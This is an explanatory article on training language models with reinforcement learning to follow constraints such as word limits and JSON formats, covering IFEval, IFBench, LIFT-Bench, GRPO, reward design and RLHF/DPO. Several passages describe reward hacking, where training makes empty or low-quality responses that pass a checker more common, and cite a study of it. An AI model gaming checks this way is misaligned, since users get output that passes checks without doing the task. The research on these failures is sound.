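# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning for instruction following and output format in language models

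## What are instruction-following and formatting errors, and how are they measured?

A prompt to a language model usually contains a task, such as summarising an article or answering a question, and often sets conditions on the reply, such as a length limit or a layout that another program can read. Models often do the task but miss the conditions. A person who asks for 200 words can still use a reply of 300, but software that expects JSON (a plain-text format for passing data between programs) may stop working if the model puts a friendly sentence before the JSON.

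Researchers call a missed condition an instruction-following error, or a formatting error if the condition concerns layout. A few lines of code can detect many of these errors, so developers can count them easily. They can also use the same code in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to make the errors rarer.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a user writes: "What is the capital of Australia? Use at most ten words, and include the word 'parliament'." The question is the *request*, meaning the task the user wants done. The word limit and the required word are *constraints*, conditions that the response must also meet. Four possible responses:

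| Response | At most ten words | Includes "parliament" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra, where the federal parliament sits, is Australia's capital." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia, and its parliament has met there since 1927." | no (14 words) | yes | yes |
| "A parliament is a place where politicians make laws." | yes | yes | no |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia and also its largest and best-known city." | no (13 words) | no | no |

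*Compliance* is the share of constraints that responses satisfy or, more strictly, the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint. The four responses above satisfy five of eight constraints (63%), and two of the four satisfy both of their constraints (50%). *Task accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct on a task with known answers. It is also 50% here, but for a different pair of responses, so neither measure can replace the other. A model that switched from the 14-word Canberra answer to the remark about politicians would gain compliance and lose accuracy.

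Many requests, such as a request for a poem, have no single correct answer. For these, researchers measure *response quality*, which is how well a response answers the request, usually as judged by another language model. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each prompt without its constraint and had it score the response from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Because the judge didn't see the constraint, its score mostly reflects how well the response did the task.

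Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage affects these errors differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, very few of which involve obeying a word limit. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. Preference training pushes it towards the responses that people prefer when they compare several. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which a person, a model or a program scores, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), work on instruction following began with SFT and human preferences, and has more recently turned to rewards computed directly by a program.

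### How a program checks a constraint

Such a program is a *checker*: it decides whether a response meets a constraint. For the ten-word limit, two lines of Python are enough.

```python
def at_most_ten_words(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 10
```

The function splits the response at every space, counts the pieces and returns true or false. It counts "best-known" as one word, though some people would count two, and it includes openings such as "Sure, here it is:" in the total. Whoever writes the checker has to decide how to count such cases, and a model's score depends on those decisions even where a user would have counted differently.

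Checking JSON takes two steps. The checker first tries to read the response as JSON at all. It then compares the result with a schema, a formal description of the fields that must appear and the type of value each one holds. For a request to name the builder of the first artificial ice rink and the year, a schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string"},
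    "year": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["name", "year"]
}
```

The response `{"name": "John Gamgee", "year": 1876}` passes. With quotation marks around 1876, it is still valid JSON but fails the schema, because the year is now a string instead of an integer. If the model puts "Here is the JSON:" in front, the response is no longer valid JSON, so it fails the first step and is never checked against the schema. `{"name": "Isaac Newton", "year": 12}` also passes, because the checker examines only the structure and not whether the values are correct.

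Code cannot check many constraints. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give the example of "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. Code can also misjudge constraints that look mechanical. In another of their examples, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type make a plain text comparison fail, so the checker reports an error where a human reader would see none.

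For constraints that need judgement, researchers use a language model as judge, which introduces errors of its own. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how reliably such judges assess instruction following, reports significant deficiencies in current ones. Most measurement therefore relies on constraints that code can check. This limits what is measured, since Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many constraints in everyday use have no easy check and that the checkable ones can look contrived.

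### IFEval

The best-known test of compliance is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, released in November 2023. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints from a list of 25 templates. Templates have slots to fill, such as N in "answer with at least N words", so one template can yield many constraints. Others forbid certain words, set the number of bullet points, ban commas, require all lower case or specify the closing phrase. One template requires the entire output to be JSON but specifies no schema, so any valid JSON satisfies it.

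Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by attaching one to three random constraints to each base request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to vary the phrasing. Finally, they edited the prompts by hand.

IFEval checks whether a response meets a constraint in two ways. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring, meant for cases like the cake email, runs the checker on eight versions of the response and counts the constraint as met if any version passes. The versions come from applying every combination of three edits, including none: removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic type, removing the first line (in case it is "Sure, here it is:"), and removing the last line (in case it is "Hope it helps."). As Zhou and colleagues point out, loose scoring can also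 pass responses that break a constraint. For example, a response that runs over a word limit can pass once its first line is removed.

There are also two ways of adding up. The instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints met ("instruction" is IFEval's word for a constraint), like the five out of eight above. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts with every constraint met, like the two out of four. Each model therefore gets four scores. These are the original results, in per cent, for GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model of the time:

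| Model | Prompt-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level strict | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |

The same GPT-4 responses can thus score from 76.9 to 85.4, depending on the metric. Papers that report a single "IFEval score" do not all use the same one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four metrics, which would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3. A difference of a few points between two papers means little unless both name the metric.

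None of the four scores measures whether the response did what the user asked. For example, the remark about politicians making laws would get full marks on all four.

### IFBench and the problem of overfitting

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated good models from mediocre ones. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that some small models, with as few as two billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored above 80%. They concluded that most models had overfitted, meaning that they had become good at IFEval's 25 templates without becoming equally good at following constraints in general. This is unsurprising, since developers had been training models for those templates. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes synthetic training data that combines requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

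Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. They collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a Python function could check. Most of the requests come from a non-public part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Human annotators checked that each request was compatible with its constraint.

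The constraints fall into seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. Some are things a user might want, such as dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD or a table with tabs between the columns. Others are more like word games, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Scoring is strict or loose, much as in IFEval. In a second mode, the model first answers the request freely, then rewrites its answer to fit the constraint.

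Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, both scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting, which surely explains part of it, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Writing a summary in which the first letters run through the alphabet would be hard even for a model that had never seen IFEval. Because IFBench is harder as well as less familiar, the raw gap probably overstates how much of a model's IFEval score comes from familiarity with the templates.

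### How common are the errors now?

Models have caught up a good deal since. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published these IFBench scores in August 2026 alongside its own new model:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 72.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 62.2 |

Developers' comparisons of their own models with rivals' deserve some suspicion, but an outside tester finds a similar top score. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. The best models still fail roughly one time in six, and some very capable ones fail more than one time in three. The exact rate also depends on the metric. Liquid AI reports prompt-level loose accuracy over five attempts per prompt, while Qwen lists its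 scores without specifying the scoring mode.

By Qwen's own figures, Claude Fable 5 scores 53.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, while Qwen3.8-Max scores 43.6. Yet Claude Fable 5 trails Qwen3.8-Max by 19 points on IFBench. General ability evidently does not guarantee compliance with this sort of constraint. Compliance may depend more on how hard a developer trains for it, though the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

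In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs published a newer benchmark, LIFT-Bench. It has 784 tasks, each of which involves drafting a document on a given topic. In most tasks, the model gets an outline and each constraint applies to a single section, for instance that the section on history should be in German. The rest have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval and IFBench. Code checks some constraints, such as language, capital letters or the number of times a word appears. A language-model judge checks the others, most of which concern what the text has to cover.

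They tested 17 models, with eight responses per task. The score is an average over constraints, so it corresponds to IFEval's instruction-level score and not to the harsher prompt-level one. For tasks with an outline, a tenth of it depends on whether the document follows the outline. A selection of the results:

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
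| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The whole-response tasks come in two sets, one with more constraints per prompt than the other, and no model scored above 0.85 on either. Even if a model meets each constraint 85% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet every constraint in a four-constraint prompt only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

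Whole-response constraints are surprisingly the harder kind, even though those prompts contain far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model but Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse on whole-response constraints. But these scores may not measure skill cleanly. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, matches GPT-5.5 on whole-response constraints while trailing it by 37 points on single-section ones. The software that generates the tasks also never checks one type of constraint against another, so some prompts may contain conflicting constraints that make a perfect score impossible. Conflicts are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text.

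The judge probably errs in the other direction, by accepting responses it should reject. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 responses, and it accepted 45 of the 78 that the humans had rejected. Scores that rest partly on this judge are likely to be somewhat too high.

LIFT-Bench also differs slightly from the older tests because its score deliberately mixes compliance with response quality. A constraint like "discuss the significance of the championships" is part of the request itself, so a model cannot do well by satisfying the format and ignoring the task. The companion dataset LIFT-Train uses the same scoring as a reward in training.

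### Answering with a single letter

Many of the constraints in these benchmarks are elaborate, but models also fail simple ones. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 multiple-choice medical questions, nearly all in Chinese. The models had to respond with only the letter of the chosen option. The DeepSeek-R1 family complied 99.2% of the time, the Llama 3 models 94.7%, Google's Gemma models 91.8%, and models with fewer than three billion parameters 87.3%. These rates are an imperfect measure of compliance because the worked examples in the prompt showed a short explanation after the letter, which conflicted with the instruction.

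On a benchmark of this size, 87.3% compliance leaves about 41,000 responses in the wrong format, which Bi and colleagues scored using fixed rules. Their software looks for a phrase such as "The answer is B". If it finds none, it takes the first option letter anywhere in the response, and if there is no letter, it marks the response wrong. A model that discusses option A, rejects it and settles on C without a stock phrase is therefore scored as having answered A. A model that reaches the length limit before naming a letter is marked wrong, even if it was about to give the correct answer. The published figures for medical accuracy therefore include some formatting error, probably mostly for the smallest models, which departed from the required format most often.

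## How does reinforcement learning reduce these errors?

Because a checker can score any response, including one nobody anticipated, developers can use it to train a model without writing example answers for the model to imitate.

### One training step

Take the earlier question about the capital of Australia. One training step goes like this:

1. The training software draws a request from a large collection, here "What is the capital of Australia?"
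2. It picks constraints from a list of templates, fills in the slots and appends the result in ordinary words: "Use at most ten words, and include the word 'parliament'." It also stores the constraints in a form that the checkers can read.
3. The model writes several responses, often 8 or 16. They differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
4. The checkers run on every response.
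5. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward, which is one number per response.
6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of high-reward responses become slightly more likely and those of low-reward responses slightly less likely.

A training run repeats this on batches of prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The model receives feedback only on which attempts passed, with no explanation of how to stay under ten words.

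### The objective

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and were the first to apply it to constraints like IFEval's. They kept the objective that developers already used for training on human preferences, but put a checker where the learned reward model had been. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

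E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a response sampled from the policy π, v(x, y) is its reward from the checker, and E is the average over such responses. π₀ is the model before training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses, and is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

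The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already writes sensible text. This matters because a checker tests only part of what makes a response good. A word-limit checker, for example, gives the same reward to a sensible ten-word answer and to ten random words. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as an asymmetry, in which failing a check is reliable evidence that a response is bad, but a bad response can still pass. When Lambert and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight, β, their models drifted further and usually scored worse on average across benchmarks. Some later work omits the penalty, and Pyatkin and colleagues, for instance, set β to zero when they trained models straight after pretraining.

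The first gains from training on constraints were modest. Lambert and colleagues trained on 14,973 prompts with constraints, mixed with an equal number of maths problems. Their 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4, and their 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 82.6 to 83.2.

### GRPO: grading on a curve

Lambert and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Much of the later work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO needs no second network, because it compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The result of that comparison is the response's *advantage*:

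advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 8 responses and 3 of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token in the passing responses and lowers the probability of every token in the failing ones, including tokens that had nothing to do with the constraint. A clipping rule removes any gain in the training objective from moving a token's probability beyond a set limit in one update, typically about 20% either way.

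Mroueh (2025) derived the general case in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a share p of the responses pass, each passing response gets an advantage of +√((1−p)/p) and each failing response gets −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger advantage in magnitude. If only one response in eight passes, it gets +2.65, while the seven failures get −0.38 each. If seven pass, the one failure gets −2.65.

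If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) This hardly matters for prompts the model has already mastered, but it's a serious problem for prompts on which every attempt fails, because the model most needs to improve on those.

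### Where the objective leads

With a single pass/fail check, one can solve the objective exactly. Let r(y) be 1 if response y passes and 0 if it fails. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has to be the same constant λ for every response:

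r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Compared with failing responses, each passing response becomes exp(1/β) times more likely. Since all passing responses get the same factor, their odds relative to each other stay as they were.

Training raises the pass rate from p to p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p). With an initial pass rate of 20% and β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is e² ≈ 7.39, and the new pass rate is 1.478/(1.478 + 0.8), or about 65%.

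Even though the odds between passing responses don't change, bad responses that pass become more common. Suppose the original 20% consisted of 15% good answers and 5% empty ones that happened to pass. At the optimum, these become 49% and 16%, so the ratio is still three to one, but the model gives empty answers about three times as often. Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a response that the original model would never write stays at zero.

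GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which widens the gap in advantage between a pass and a failure. At a pass rate of 20%, the gap is 2.5 instead of 1. By Mroueh's formula, the optimum of the first round is then a pass rate of about 97% for the same β. Mroueh also proved that, under mild conditions, repeated rounds settle at a pass rate above the original one, though the proof ignores clipping.

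Real training usually stops far short of these optima. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a pass and used β = 0.05 for their final 8B model, so the factor would be e²⁰⁰. At that optimum, the model would pass almost every time on any prompt where it could pass at all, but its IFEval score rose by only 1.3 points. The formula shows the direction of training, but how far the model moves depends more on the number of steps and on whether what it learns from the training prompts helps with new ones.

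### Rewarding several constraints at once

Most training prompts now have several constraints, and developers must decide how to combine the verdicts into one reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives a simple example, in which the response must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and have exactly three bullet points. An all-or-nothing reward pays only if a response meets all three constraints. A fractional reward pays the share that it meets. A weighted sum lets some constraints count for more than others. The table below gives the bullet points a weight of 0.6 and the other two constraints 0.2 each:

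| Response | All or nothing | Fraction met | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails only to mention Paris | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Has the wrong number of bullet points | 0 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Meets none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing reward matches what a user wants, but it's often zero. If a model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of five constraints, it meets all five once in 32 attempts on average. A group of 16 responses would then contain no passing response about 60% of the time, and GRPO would provide no learning signal from that group.

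Fractional rewards make such blank groups rarer, but they don't show which constraint a response broke. The two middle responses in the table break different constraints and get the same fractional reward. A response that breaks a constraint can also get a positive advantage if the rest of its group scored lower.

Experiments disagree about which reward works better. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, and *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) both compared the two, using the same training set of 16,000 prompts and the same three small models. These are the shares of IFEval prompts with every constraint met:

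| Model | Zhang and colleagues: all or nothing | Zhang and colleagues: fraction | *Rubrics to Tokens*: all or nothing | *Rubrics to Tokens*: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.0 | 85.8 | 83.0 | 84.3 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the fractional reward did better here and in 17 of 21 comparisons overall. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, however, the all-or-nothing reward did better for two of the three models on IFEval and for all three on IFBench. With the fractional reward, training of Llama 3.2 3B became unstable, and the model ended up below its starting score of 70.6.

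He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, also favour the all-or-nothing reward. They trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a language-model judge as the checker. Its score on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 53.6 with the fractional one. They report 55.7 for an equal mix of the two, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8, so the mix may have come last. A model that already meets every criterion on half its prompts earns the all-or-nothing reward often, which might explain the result, but wouldn't explain why the weakest model in *Rubrics to Tokens* also did better with that reward. Because the same data and models have given opposite rankings, the choice of reward probably matters less than other details of the training set-up.

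Developers also disagree about whether to give partial credit. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe with 14,000 prompts that Python can check, a response earns a reward only if it meets every constraint. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes partial credit during training, but the team counts only full compliance when evaluating the model.

Partial credit also interacts badly with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that seven responses meet four of five constraints and the eighth meets all five. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get if it met one constraint and the other seven met none. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects: small differences in reward turn into large updates, and the algorithm treats a group that meets nearly every constraint the same as one that meets almost none. The open model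 *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained without the division, which avoids the inflation.

Other refinements make the reward more detailed. *ScopeIF* (2026) gives partial credit for near misses, so a response 5 words over a limit scores higher than one 100 words over. This credit is always smaller than the reward for meeting one more constraint, so near misses can't raise the score more than complying would. *LsrIF* (2026) scores only the branch of a conditional instruction that applies. If a prompt says to apologise when the customer is angry and to offer a discount otherwise, a plain average would score both branches. For instructions that come in sequence, *LsrIF* reduces the reward for later steps when earlier ones have failed.

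*Rubrics to Tokens* divides the reward among the tokens of a response. A separate model estimates which tokens are responsible for meeting or breaking each constraint. If the prompt forbids the word "ride" and the response contains it, most of the penalty applies to that word and its neighbours instead of the whole text. Combined with the all-or-nothing reward, this raised Llama 3.2 3B's IFEval score from 76.2 to 79.5. In a test on a model of similar size, it increased computing time by 8.5%.

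### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also published a training recipe called IF-RLVR. They draw requests at random from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data and append one to about six constraints to each. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 templates and from 29 new ones, called IFTrain. They do not train on the 58 constraint types in IFBench.

Some IFTrain constraints are more like drills than things a user would want. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists constraints such as repeating a phrase several times with one word changed each time, and copying the text between two character positions. Another requires the model to copy an instruction word for word instead of carrying it out.

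Some random combinations of constraints are impossible to satisfy, such as all capitals with all lower case, so the software checks a table of conflicts before combining constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Training used GRPO with 16 samples per prompt, and 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. When a prompt has several constraints, the reward is a weighted sum. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with a maximum of three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.

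For their main result, Pyatkin and colleagues started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through supervised and preference training but not Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, so the starting scores are a little lower than the finished model's.

| | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| **IFEval** | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| **IFBench** | 25.5 | 44.6 |
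| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Pyatkin and colleagues raised the IFEval score by 11 points, compared with 1.3 in the original Tülu 3 work by Lambert and colleagues, which began from the same starting point. Pyatkin and colleagues used at least four times as many prompts with constraints, added more types of constraint, replaced PPO with GRPO, and left out maths problems. They also trained their model for a single task, while Lambert and colleagues wanted one that did well on everything. It's hard to say how much each change contributed.

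The IFBench gain is the more informative of the two because the model had never trained on those constraint types. Newer models also improved on IFBench. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), IF-RLVR raised average IFBench compliance from 27.0 to 44.9 across five model configurations, though response quality fell. Other developers have adopted the recipe. Olmo 3's developers used 30,186 of these prompts to train their reasoning model and 38,000 to train their ordinary chat model, and Instella-MoE's developers later reused part of the Olmo 3 data.

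### Why there is room to improve

This kind of reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes, so it depends on the model getting things right at least occasionally. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *VERIF* before training by sampling many responses to each IFEval prompt from two models. They computed pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k responses meets every constraint. Pass@64 was over 20% higher than pass@1, the ordinary score, so the models could already produce a compliant response to many of the prompts they usually failed.

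Peng and colleagues trained models using GRPO with 16 samples per prompt on about 22,000 prompts, each with six constraints on average. Code checked length, format and keywords, and a language model judged the rest. The reward was the average of two pass/fail scores, one for the constraints checked by code and one for those judged by the language model. Training raised the strict prompt-level score on IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5 for the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, and from 59.9 to 75.6 for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek.

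Pass@64 is only a rough guide to what training can achieve. With 64 attempts, a model will sometimes hit an exact sentence count by luck, and training can build on those lucky responses only if they have something in common that the model can repeat. The gains also depend on what the model already knows. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues found that training raised scores on format, punctuation and length constraints close to the maximum, but helped much less with constraints on which language to write in. They suggest that checker rewards are better at correcting lapses than at adding knowledge.

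### When every sample fails

If a model passes a prompt once in 64 attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts will contain no passes 78% of the time. Discarding such groups, as Instella-MoE's developers do, keeps them from diluting the update, but the model then learns little from its hardest prompts.

One remedy is to change how the advantage is calculated. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues compare each response with a fixed score of 50% as well as with its group. If every response in a group fails all its constraints, they all get a negative advantage instead of zero. The researchers also sample at several temperatures (settings for how random the output is) to make identical rewards less common, and they cap the size of the advantages. With 8 samples per prompt, ordinary GRPO raised the share of their own test prompts on which Gemma 2 2B met every constraint from 18.8% to 29.0%, and GRPO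 with all the changes raised it to 32.8%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the changes made almost no difference, with 25.2% compared with 24.8% for ordinary GRPO. This may be because a negative advantage makes the model less likely to repeat a response but doesn't give it a better one to learn from.

Hindsight instruction Replay, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, turns failed responses into successful ones by changing the prompt. For example, the 14-word answer about Canberra mentions parliament but breaks the ten-word limit. The software deletes the word limit from the prompt, so the same answer meets the remaining instructions and gets a reward of 1. The original pair stays in the training data with a reward of 0. Because the two prompts differ only in the word limit, training on both pairs should help the model learn which constraint the answer broke.

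For each prompt, the model writes six responses, and the software replays two of the failures. Early in training it favours responses in which the model was less certain of its wording, for the sake of variety. Later it gives more weight to those that met more constraints. The results, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning with a fractional reward:

| Model | IFEval: start | Ordinary RL | Replay | IFBench: start | Ordinary RL | Replay |
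|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.2 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 26.2 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.4 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

Choosing the failures at random gave somewhat lower scores than selecting them carefully, but still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on IFBench for all three models. Random choice kept about half of the IFBench gain, so the replay itself and the choice of failures seem to matter about equally. The method is limited because a replayed response never demonstrates the constraint that the software deleted, so if no response ever stays under ten words, replay can't give the model an example that does.

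*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, March 2026) tries to fill that gap by using group-level language feedback to get the model to produce a real success. When no response in a group passes, the software gives the model its failed attempts with a written critique of each and prompts it to try again. For constraints, the critiques come from the checkers, whose code is translated into plain language. If a new attempt passes, it replaces one of the failures in the group, so the advantages are no longer all zero. The model also trains on the revision task, which should make later revisions better.

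Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 3,798 prompts from the IFTrain data:

| Model | IFEval: start | GRPO | With feedback | IFBench: start | GRPO | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.5 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.6 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 |

They also report that injecting the successful revisions cut the number of groups with no reward by 32%, but they seem to have measured this on open-ended chat, not on prompts with constraints. If so, it is unclear how often the method fixes such groups when the prompts have constraints.

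The two methods improve on ordinary reinforcement learning by similar amounts on IFBench, 3.6 to 4.2 points for replay and 2.7 to 4.3 for feedback. Four points is only 12 of the benchmark's 300 prompts, so any one of these gains could be chance. But all five models improved, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same model and data.

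## How does this differ from preference-based alignment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference-based alignment, differs from training with checkers mainly in where the reward comes from.

Suppose a user asks how to keep houseplants alive during a two-week holiday, and wants exactly three bullet points. Response A is polished:

- Water each plant thoroughly the day before you leave, until water runs out of the pot.
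- Move the pots away from sunny windows so that the soil dries more slowly.
- Stand them close together, which keeps the air around them humid.
- For thirsty plants, run a cotton string from a jar of water into the soil.

Response B is plain:

- Water them before you go.
- Keep them out of the sun.
- Ask a neighbour to check on them.

A checker that counts bullet points fails A and passes B. A person comparing the two might well pick A, because they didn't count or because they don't mind an extra tip.

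### RLHF step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, usually one that has been through SFT. They then collect comparisons and train a *reward model* to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the original model against the reward model's scores.

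In a comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 3.1 and response B a score of 1.6, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 82%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. If they picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores change little. If they picked B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, which can include length and style as well as substance.

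The reinforcement learning step has the same objective as before, with the reward model's score r in place of the checker's verdict v. Here the KL penalty also helps keep the model away from text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Some developers still omit the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, reports RLHF without it. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 pairs, then ran GRPO for about 800 steps with eight responses per prompt. Apart from the source of the reward, this is the same loop as in IF-RLVR.

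### What DPO removes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy derived earlier, π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The derivation used pass/fail rewards, but it works for any reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Since Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, it cancels. For a pair in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss:

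loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63.

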